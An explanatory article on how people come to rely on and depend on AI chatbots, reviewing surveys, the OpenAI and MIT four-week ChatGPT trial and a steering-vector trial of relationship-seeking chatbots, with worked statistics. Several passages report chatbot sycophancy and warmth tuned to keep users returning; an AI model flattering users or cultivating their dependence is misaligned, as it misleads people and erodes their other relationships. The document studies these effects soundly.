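# Long-term reliance on AI chatbots: when helpful or sociable conversation turns into dependence

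## What reliance and dependence on a chatbot mean

AI chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle tasks from writing code to planning a meal. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI sell social or romantic conversation. People use both kinds for company and comfort as well as practical help. Many use them daily, and some come to feel that they cannot do without them. Psychologists, companies and legislators disagree about when this habit is harmful, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

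Emotional dependence often starts by accident. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague who will receive it. The chatbot replies with sympathy, and the worker has found a listener without looking for one. Shi and colleagues compare this to how friendships form at work.

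### How common social use is

Estimates of how many adults use AI for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to a third, depending on the question and who is counted. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial began. In the past year, 33% of the sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this group (68%) used general-purpose assistants, and 5% used products designed for companionship. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to a month-long study of talking to AI, so the 33% figure may be too high.

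American figures for all adults are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which about half used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to a chart from the same survey (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). For US teenagers, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures of 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

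*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger number, classing 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The definition includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which is amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, while 20% had used it when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys differ much less than their headline figures do.

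Shares rise again when only users of the technology are counted. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, it was almost half. Social use looks small when conversations are counted instead of people. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude.

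### One user, several terms

Suppose Ruth, who lives alone, talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening. She tells it about her day and asks what to cook. She could ring her sister or open a cookbook, so this is **reliance**: she regularly turns to a chatbot for something she could get elsewhere or do herself. The term is neutral. If the connection fails one night and Ruth doesn't mind reading a novel instead, no stronger term, such as dependence, applies. Talking for an hour each evening would not by itself change that.

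If Ruth names the chatbot, looks forward to its greeting and speaks of it as a friend, she has formed an **attachment**, an emotional bond. Nguyen and colleagues hold that such a bond can be meaningful without undermining a person's wellbeing or autonomy. Under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describing trauma or a family conflict does not count as attachment unless the user also depends emotionally on the replies or uses the language of a relationship.

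Ruth may feel a little sad each time she says goodnight to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues call this **separation distress**, a term that also covers sadness at losing the chatbot altogether. People feel something similar when a good friend leaves, so mild separation distress is weak evidence of harm. Ruth would show **emotional dependence** if she felt that she needed the chatbot and could not settle during an outage. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT users a scale that covers both the sense of need and the distress at separation.

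**Problematic use** is excessive or compulsive use that damages a person's health, work or relationships. Ruth now talks to the chatbot until three in the morning, arrives late for work and has stopped seeing her sister. She has tried to cut down and failed. Dependence and problematic use can each occur without the other. If Ruth panicked during outages but slept well and saw her family, she would be dependent, but her use would not be problematic. A neighbour who stays up every night asking a chatbot history questions, and thinks of it as an encyclopedia, has problematic use but no bond with the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists "epistemic rabbit holes" as a separate type from pseudosocial companionship and escapist roleplay.

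**Addiction** is the most contested of the terms. Psychologists who study behavioural addictions often look for six components:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience);
- the person uses it to alter their mood;
- they need more of it for the same effect (tolerance);
- they feel bad without it (withdrawal);
- it interferes with the rest of life (conflict);
- attempts to cut down fail (relapse).

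The formal diagnoses closest to chatbot dependence are for video gaming. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires five within twelve months. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 criteria are impaired control over gaming, giving it growing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, typically over a year. Ruth's three bad weeks would not meet either standard, even if she had spent them gaming.

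Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, and critics doubt the concept because they see too little evidence of real impairment. Shen and colleagues respond with 334 Reddit entries in which users describe conflict, relapse and other symptoms from the addiction literature. The entries are good evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common they are, because the researchers searched for people who already used words such as "addiction" and "hooked".

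Nguyen and colleagues use the term emotional overreliance for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, as when Ruth lets the chatbot decide whether her anger at her sister is justified. They distinguish how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens as a result. In 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour on their overreliance list, and 10.5% contained an observable harm. Some harms may be missing from the second figure, because people may never mention lost sleep or a neglected friend in a chat. The first figure may overstate overreliance, since the most frequent behaviour on the list was sharing one's private life, which does not count as a sign of attachment on its own under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?*.

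### Reliance that a person would endorse

These definitions leave open when reliance is acceptable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude. It proposes this test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Its example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it.

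When a shopkeeper needs a script to rename 400 photographs, the test clearly favors providing it. The test is harder to apply to a trainee programmer who said last week that she wants to improve, but who tonight wants code and no lesson. Askell and colleagues treat a stated wish to improve one's abilities as changing the situation. Yet the trainee might reflect carefully and still put tonight's deadline ahead of her longer-term goal. Giving her the code and offering to go through it tomorrow seems to respect both wishes. If she declines the offer every night for six months, the case for saying she endorses her reliance gets weaker, even though her stated wishes haven't changed.

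Ruth's case is harder. She is lonely and says the chatbot is enough, so by her own account she endorses her reliance. But she is judging a habit she still has, perhaps after years without a close friend to compare the chatbot with, and a chatbot that agrees with her may have helped form her judgement. Some people do prefer solitude, though, and others have little choice. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by health conditions, relies on AI to meet social needs and might realistically have no conversation at all without it.

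Under the constitution, Claude can provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution also warns against paternalism. This guidance rules out both turning Ruth away and simply congratulating her on having found all the company she needs. But the test depends on what Ruth would endorse on reflection, and that guess is left to a product whose maker earns money when she returns. Asking her again after a week away would be better evidence than asking her mid-conversation. In the Elon group, 20% had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

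Askell and colleagues add that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship has real value, not because they feel compelled to. Psychologists similarly distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it.

### What draws people back

Shen and colleagues use the term "AI Genie" for what the experiences they studied on Reddit have in common: users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Several features of chatbots contribute to this, and each can help people as well as keep them using the chatbot.

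The most obvious reason people rely on chatbots is that they are always available. Friends and therapists may be asleep at two in the morning or busy just after a quarrel, but a chatbot answers at once. For someone with nobody to call, that can make a bad night bearable. Shi and colleagues argue that it also makes people seem unreliable by comparison, which makes it harder to go back to them. In the Elon survey, 20% said their AI was at times more reliable than friends or family.

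Telling a chatbot something personal also carries little social risk, because it embarrasses and burdens nobody. In the Elon group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Telling a chatbot first may prepare someone to tell a doctor or a partner, or it may replace that conversation. One respondent valued being able to voice suicidal feelings to AI without fear of judgement or action. Such feelings are easier to disclose when nobody will intervene, but the lack of intervention is also dangerous.

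A chatbot's warmth matters because it does comfort people. Research reviewed by Shi and colleagues shows that people often rate AI replies as more supportive than human ones. In the Elon group, 51% said that talking to AI helped when they were stressed or upset. Some chatbots also invite a bond through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest, which researchers call relationship-seeking. This comfort can steady a person enough to deal with the day. It can also suggest a concern that the chatbot does not have, although many users recognise this. One wrote that AI does not care about them but is good at making them feel as if it does.

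A chatbot that remembers past conversations spares people from retelling their story, which helps someone with a long illness or a complicated family. It also means that a user who leaves loses a listener who knows their history. Shi and colleagues think memory strengthens attachment so much that they want regulators to limit what chatbots carry over between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations.

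Agreement is the hardest of these features to judge from outside. A person who has put up with unfair treatment for years may need to hear that their complaint is reasonable, but hearing this does damage when the complaint is unfair. Sycophancy means affirming users' views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. In the Elon group, 55% said AI validates their feelings, and 35% said their bot at times agrees with them too much. Shi and colleagues blame sycophancy partly on commercial incentives, since companies that optimise for time spent and return visits have reason to train agreeable systems.

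### Kinds of evidence

Researchers look for dependence in four places.

- **Questionnaires** ask people to rate statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", an item that *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examines; how well such scales capture dependence is a question in its own right.
- **Choices** show whom or what a person turns to when a friend, a chatbot and their own effort are all available.
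- **Conversation logs** show what users and chatbots wrote, without relying on anyone's recollection.
- **The end of access**, through an outage, a shutdown or an experimenter's decision, shows how people cope without the chatbot.

All four can mislead about causes. Suppose a survey finds that the heaviest chatbot users are the loneliest. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought it out, or a lost job may have led to both. To avoid this problem, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they recruit perhaps a thousand people and a computer assigns each of them at random to one version of a chatbot, another version, or none. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age and everything nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the assigned treatment is the likely cause.

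Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine forms of daily ChatGPT use, with no group that went without a chatbot. They can therefore compare voice with text, but a change across all nine groups might come from the holidays or the season. Participants also made their own choices after assignment, such as how many minutes a day they talked, and random assignment can't establish the effects of those choices.

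Then there is the size of a difference. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Imagine that two groups in such a trial finish 0.15 points apart, which means little until one knows how much people vary anyway. At the start their participants averaged 2.22 with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, of 0.77. A standardised effect size divides the difference by that spread:

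effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation = 0.15 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.2

Because the units cancel out, researchers can compare results from a 4-point scale and a 100-point scale. A common rule of thumb treats an effect of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At 0.2, the groups overlap almost completely. If you pick one person at random from each group, the person from the lonelier group will be the lonelier of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.8, that rises to about 71%.

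An average also doesn't show how an effect was distributed. An effect of 0.2 might mean that everyone changed slightly, or that a few people changed a great deal while most did not change. The second possibility deserves attention in research on dependence because, in the logs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, five of the 114 conversations contained 61% of the messages flagged for overreliance.

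## Four weeks of daily conversation with ChatGPT: the OpenAI and MIT trial

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employed four of the paper's eleven authors. Researchers have since published three rather different accounts of the same 981 participants. In March 2025 the team reported that voice and text, and personal and impersonal topics, had affected people differently. They revised the paper later that year and no longer found a significant effect of the version a person had used. In June 2026 Shi and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, reported that a month of personal conversation had made people keener to take their problems to AI and less keen to take them to other people.

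### The design

Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A computer assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three modes with one of three kinds of topic. The modes were typing, speaking to a neutral voice with a professional manner, and speaking to an engaging voice that the researchers had set up to be more expressive. Within each mode, a third of the participants could talk about anything. Another third received a personal prompt each day, such as to reflect on what they were grateful for, and the rest received a non-personal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

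Each group had about 109 members. The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per participant per day. Participants averaged a little over five minutes of use a day, though a few reached nearly half an hour. Most people therefore used the chatbot about as much as the instructions asked. At half an hour every evening, Ruth would have been among the heaviest users in the trial.

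The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often a person lacks company or feels left out | 1 to 4 |
| Social interaction | How many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in and could ask for help | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | A sense of needing the chatbot, and distress at separation | 1 to 5 |
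| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use and its consequences | 1 to 5 |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people are better or worse off after a month with it than after a month without it. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the project's two 2025 papers, linked ChatGPT use to reduced loneliness and less contact with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that either change could have come from the season.

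Experiments that address the missing comparison disagree so far. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared companion chatbot users with a control group in a sample of 183 people and found no simple overall effect on social health or loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment from the economics research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults, in which chatbot conversations seemed to leave people lonelier. Both results could be right, because an effect too small to detect among 183 people can be detectable in a sample 65 times larger.

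### How the result changed

In the March 2025 version, people who spoke to ChatGPT appeared to end the month somewhat less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Compared with open conversation, personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness and slightly less dependence. Non-personal topics were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

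The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of the experimental conditions on how people scored at the end. The conditions did change the conversations, including both what people wrote and how the AI replied.

One reason to trust the revision more is the number of comparisons. Setting two voices against text, and two kinds of topic against open conversation, on four outcomes, gives 16 tests. Suppose that no assignment had any effect, that each test had the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and that the tests were independent. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be

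1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Analyzing light and heavy users separately adds tests, which further raises the risk of false positives. Statistical corrections address this by setting a stricter threshold for each result.

The result for personal topics shows how small the differences were. In the revision, Fang and colleagues give a coefficient of b = −0.087 for the effect of personal topics on emotional dependence, which was not significant after correction. The letter b conventionally marks a coefficient in the outcome's own units, here points on the scale from 1 to 5. On that reading, people with personal topics finished 0.087 points lower than people with open conversation, other things being equal. The score averages nine statements, so the total difference per person is

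0.087 × 9 ≈ 0.8 steps

That difference is what would result if four in five people marked one statement one step lower and left their other eight answers unchanged. Even if the difference is real, hardly anyone would notice it in themselves.

The March findings about heavy users are also unreliable because random assignment balances the whole groups, but not the heavy users within them, since people chose how long to talk after they were assigned. For example, people of all kinds might enjoy the engaging voice enough to talk to it for ten minutes a day, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Ten-minute users in the voice group would then be less lonely than those in the text group, even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

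A null result also has to be read against the size of the trial. Each mode had about 327 people. For a simple comparison of two such groups, the smallest standardised effect that researchers would detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22

This is 0.17 points on the loneliness scale, which has a standard deviation of 0.77. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive than this, while correcting for multiple tests makes it less sensitive. The trial could probably have detected a medium-sized difference between voice and text. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.1, or a larger effect confined to a single combination, such as engaging voice with personal topics, which had only about 109 participants.

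### Heavier use and worse outcomes

The revised paper still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The March version listed these outcomes as more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with other people.

The extra minutes may not have caused the harm. Suppose that Ruth and a neighbour join the trial with the same loneliness score, and that Ruth's sister moves abroad in the second week. Ruth starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day and finishes the month lonelier than her neighbour, who kept to five. Her sister's departure explains both her longer use and her greater loneliness. Adjusting for starting scores would not reveal this, because the two women started with the same score. Ruth might even have ended up lonelier without the chatbot.

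Dependence could easily lead to heavier use rather than result from it, since someone who begins to feel that they need the chatbot will open it more often. Part of the correlation between time spent with the chatbot and problematic use is almost built in, because a questionnaire about excessive use will tend to give higher scores to people who use the product a lot.

In the revised paper, participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to show more dependence and problematic use. These associations can help identify who might be at risk, but they raise the same doubts about cause, because depending on a chatbot could also lead someone to trust and like it more.

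The random assignment to modes provides only a weak test of whether longer use causes dependence. If the engaging voice kept people talking longer, and longer talk caused dependence, the engaging-voice group should have finished more dependent. The trial detected no such difference, but the effect could have been too small to detect. Suppose the voice added two minutes a day and each extra daily minute added 0.05 points of dependence. The groups would then differ by 0.1 points, little more than the personal-topics difference that failed the significance test. The null result is therefore compatible with no harm from extra minutes, but also with an effect that would matter a good deal to someone who talks for two hours a day. Settling the question would take a trial that randomly assigns the amount of use, with some people at five minutes and others at an hour, or one that takes the chatbot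 away.

### What ChatGPT's own logs add

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) combined their own analysis of the trial with a study of ordinary ChatGPT use outside it. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for affective cues, or signs of emotional engagement. (The abstract on MIT's website gives more than 4 million.) They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months, and 4,076 users answered a survey.

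Very high use was again associated with more self-reported signs of dependence, both in the trial and on the platform. The pattern therefore also occurs among people whom researchers had not told to chat every day. This does not show that heavy use causes these signs, because everyone on the platform chose how much to use it.

The more informative result is how unevenly emotional use is spread. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most affective cues, much as a handful of conversations dominated the logs that Nguyen and colleagues studied. This affects how to read the trial. Suppose that one person in a hundred is prone to serious dependence, and that personal conversation raises such a person's score by two whole points on the five-point scale. Each group of 109 would contain about one of them, and the group's average would rise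 by

2 ÷ 109 ≈ 0.02 points

If chatting made only a small percentage of users dependent, a comparison of averages in a trial of this size would not detect it, even though a product with hundreds of millions of users would have millions of such people. The trial is therefore good evidence about what happens to a typical adult who chats for five minutes a day, but weak evidence about the people who worry clinicians most.

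Phang and colleagues were also cautious about voice, calling its effects on emotional wellbeing highly nuanced. They found that these effects depended on a person's emotional state at the start and on total time spent using the chatbot. The finding about emotional state is the more reliable of the two, because being assigned a voice could not have changed how people felt at the start.

### Changing whom people want to talk to

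The 2026 analysis concerns a question outside the four main outcomes. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. On average they started out preferring humans. Shi and colleagues report the following changes:

| Topics | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
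| Open | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

The non-personal group makes this more persuasive than a before-and-after comparison. Its members used the same model for the same four weeks but didn't have a daily conversation about their own lives. The season or general familiarity with ChatGPT should have affected them too.

The size of the shift is harder to judge because Shi and colleagues do not state whether the figures are relative changes or points on a scale. If preference for AI had started at 30 out of 100, a relative rise of 11.6% would take it to 33.5, while a rise of 11.6 points would take it to 41.6. They also report no significance tests, although their chart shows standard errors.

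The researchers interpret the shift as path dependence, a term from decision-making research for how earlier choices shape later ones. In their account, choosing a path makes it seem easier and raises the threshold for switching to another. The same happens between people. Someone who tells a colleague about a family problem and gets a kind reply will probably go back to that colleague, and over time confide less in others.

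With a chatbot, the process might start when Ruth asks for questions to put to her doctor at an upcoming appointment and mentions that she is frightened. The reply is kinder than she expected, and she raises her opinion of what a chatbot can do. The next time she is frightened, she goes to it first. Her sister may be just as kind, but Ruth has stopped asking her and so gets no new evidence of that. Shi and colleagues expect the pull to be stronger than with a human confidant because a chatbot is always available.

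Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI companions, where many members had not set out to find one. This suggests that emotional support can begin during an ordinary task, but it doesn't show how often ordinary tasks lead to it, because the analysis leaves out people who only wanted help with something like an email and stopped there.

In the trial, the non-personal group resembles people who use ChatGPT only for information, and their preferences for AI and for humans barely changed. Routine use therefore seems not to be enough to change preferences unless the conversation turns personal. The open group is closer to everyday life because nobody steered its members towards or away from their feelings. Their preference for AI rose nearly as much as in the personal group, while their preference for humans fell about half as much. This fits the idea that people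 drift into personal talk when left to themselves, but showing it would require checking that the people who drifted were the ones whose preferences changed.

Shi and colleagues go further and call path dependence "a feature of ordinary exposure", one reason they want regulation to cover general-purpose assistants. This description is a little too strong, because being told to discuss something personal every day for a month is not ordinary use, and a third of the participants talked with a chatbot voice that the researchers designed to be engaging.

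### Why preference moved and dependence did not

The personal-topics group showed the largest shift towards preferring AI, yet its dependence score was, if anything, slightly lower than the open group's. Both findings can be true because people can prefer something without needing it. Participants may have learned that ChatGPT was better at discussing personal problems than they had expected. Four weeks at five minutes a day is plenty of time to learn that, but it may be far too little to become distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, particularly as participants had access to it every day.

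The two results also come from different kinds of analysis. Fang and colleagues tested whether dependence differed between groups and corrected for the number of tests, while Shi and colleagues describe how much preference changed within each group. A clear change in one group and almost none in another suggests that the groups differ, but that difference needs its own test. Analyzing the preference scores the same way as the dependence scores might shrink the contrast between the two findings.

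Another possible explanation is that people who spent a month confiding in a chatbot at a researcher's request felt pressure to say they liked doing so, either to be consistent or because they had guessed what the study was about. The non-personal group would not have felt this pressure. People may be less willing to agree that they need the chatbot or get upset without it, so the same pressure might not have affected the dependence scores.

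Shi and colleagues accept that stated preferences may not match behaviour, so even a real change in preference might not alter what people do. The trial found no significant effect of topic on its measure of social interaction, which is mildly reassuring. But that measure mainly covers the size of a person's social circle, so it could miss a change such as Ruth not confiding in her sister for a month. If their explanation is right, people in the personal-topics group would go on choosing AI after the trial and find it harder to go back to friends. Testing that would require recording whom they turned to over the following months.

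## A trial of chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot was tuned to befriend the user, which the ChatGPT trial had not isolated in its comparison of voices and topics. Between April and June 2025, they gave 2,028 UK adults versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to openly friendship-seeking. For four weeks they tracked how much people enjoyed the conversations and how sad they were when the conversations ended. Enjoyment of the friendlier versions faded while sadness at parting grew. In their paper, published in December 2025, they use a distinction from research on drug addiction to treat this pattern as an early signal of dependence.

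### Liking and wanting

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount the experiments that persuaded them that wanting something is different from liking it, even though people mostly want what they like. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Experimenters can observe pleasure in rats because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any reward of their own accord. Yet they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, so they liked the sugar without wanting it. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats ate more without showing more pleasure.

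Robinson and Berridge built on these results to propose that repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to reminders of it. Wanting grows, while liking stays the same or declines. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, though they liked it about as much as ever. Someone whose desire follows their enjoyment will lose interest when they stop enjoying something. A growing gap between wanting and liking makes this less likely, so researchers look for that gap before any harm is visible. Robinson and Berridge now think the theory also applies to some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling.

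People can want something in this sense without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too small to feel, while insisting that it delivered nothing. A questionnaire would not have detected their wanting. For everyday habits, though, asking people may work reasonably well. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, had 411 young adults press keys to move towards or away from app logos on a screen. Participants in general were quicker to approach social media logos than other logos. Problematic users differed from the others in the urges they reported, but not in this automatic pull.

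### How a steering vector sets the dose

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Meta model used in the trial, each list has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers, each of which revises it. The model uses the final result to predict the next token. Partway through, the numbers carry information about tone as well as subject matter. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

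new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ (lambda), or dose, sets how much of the vector is added to the model's activations. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 5, and the vector was 0.4, 1 and −0.2. A multiplier of +1 would give 2.4, 0 and 4.8. A multiplier of −1 would give 1.6, −2 and 5.2, and +0.5 would change each activation half as much as +1. The later layers then work from the altered numbers, which makes the reply warmer or colder. At zero, the model behaves as Meta released it.

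To find a vector that changed friendliness, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write 5,510 test cases, most of which survived a quality check. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The warm replies contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Training then adjusted v to increase this quantity across the pairs:

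d × [log(P₁(warm) ÷ P₀(warm)) − log(P₁(cold) ÷ P₀(cold))]

Here P₀ is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and P₁ is the probability after steering. The direction d is randomly +1 or −1, for adding or subtracting the vector v. If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.4. When d is −1, the whole quantity is positive only if the bracket is negative, so subtracting v has to favour the cold reply, and one vector therefore works in both directions.

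The researchers tried nine layers and chose layer 31, where they could strongly control friendliness with little loss of coherence. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, while ratings of clarity and coherence hardly changed.

Instructing a model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked the models to be less friendly, the relationship-seeking scores of instructed models fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while those of strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25 points. The unsteered model (dose 0) was as easy to sway as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons leave it out and are between the two positive doses (+0.5 and +1) and the two negative ones (−0.5 and −1).

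Tuning the chatbot to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who got a warmer chatbot probably also got a more agreeable one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this scale and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28, making it more relationship-seeking than the original Llama.

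### Twenty conversations, or one

Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday, up to 20 times. A computer also assigned each participant to one of two kinds of topic. Half chose from 25 emotional and personal subjects, such as health, career and relationships. The other half chose from 25 UK policy questions, on which the model had instructions to argue in favour. The two groups therefore differed in how the model behaved as well as in subject, which complicates any comparison between them.

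The trial also varied the chatbot's memory. For half the participants, another model (GPT-4o) summarised each conversation and passed the summaries to the chatbot. The other half used a chatbot with no memory of the previous day's conversation. The five doses, two kinds of topic and two memory settings make 20 combinations of about 100 people each, but every comparison pools many of these combinations. The test of memory, for instance, compares two groups of about 1,000 people.

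Another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered questions again about a month later. Their answers show the effects of a brief conversation and how people were doing after a month without further sessions. But they joined a separate study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to either one session or a month of sessions.

### An advantage that shrank

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over 19 further sessions that comes to

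19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

Slightly more than half of the change came from people growing fonder of a chatbot that did not seek a relationship with them. "Declining appeal" is an accurate description of the relationship-seeking versions, but they lost only about 3 points in a month, and people still found them more engaging at the end.

Ratings of helpfulness, unlike those of engagement, were almost the same for warm and cold versions throughout, which suggests that people were not just getting bored with the study or careless with the sliders. The warm versions left people feeling about 3 points more positive after a conversation than the cold ones did, but this difference shrank over the month, much as it did for engagement.

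This result matters for how companies train chatbots, because developers commonly collect users' preferences after single interactions and train their models to score well on them. A company that relied on first-session ratings in this trial would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the warm versions by a factor of nearly three, and would have missed that users were coming to rate the plainer ones more highly. However, the participants were paid to come back, and ordinary users might not stay with a plain chatbot long enough to like it more.

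Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. With drugs, by contrast, larger doses usually deepen dependence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects an "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a machine that is almost human, and think that claims of lived experience may have put people off. The trial tested only five levels, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28, so a company that made its chatbot a little warmer would have moved it closer to the peak.

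### Sadder to leave, less understood

Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with several statements about the chatbot. One statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", measured separation distress. Others covered whether participants felt understood and whether they relied on the chatbot.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Warm versions compared with cold | Trend over the month |
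|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Up 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Down 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
| Reliance | 2.7 points higher | Gap between emotional and political topics widened |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher | Asked only before and after |

Growing attachment is not worrying in itself, since friends and couples also lose the excitement of the first weeks as their bond deepens. Kirk and colleagues answer that people should feel better understood as a friendship deepens, but participants felt less understood over time. This is their best argument against a benign reading, because it rests on what people said about the relationship and not just on fading novelty. But a more capable model might have done better. Llama-3.1-70B was already far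 smaller than the leading models of 2025, and a month is long enough to notice its limits.

Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a warm manner did. The gap between emotional and political topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This fits the ChatGPT trial, in which personal topics shifted people's preferences towards AI and non-personal ones did not. Someone who brings their problems to a chatbot every day may come to rely on it as a confidant even if its manner is reserved.

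Memory made little difference. It had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, and little on most other outcomes, although 84% of those with the remembering version noticed that it was personalised. It did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points compared with 14 for a warm manner. Memory may have mattered little partly because people thought the warm versions remembered more about them even when these remembered nothing. The finding weakens the case that Shi and colleagues make for limiting what chatbots carry over between sessions, though it concerns summaries of a few weeks of short chats rather than years of shared history.

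### Saying goodbye

To observe what participants did as well as what they said, Kirk and colleagues told them at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but didn't change their pay. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye.

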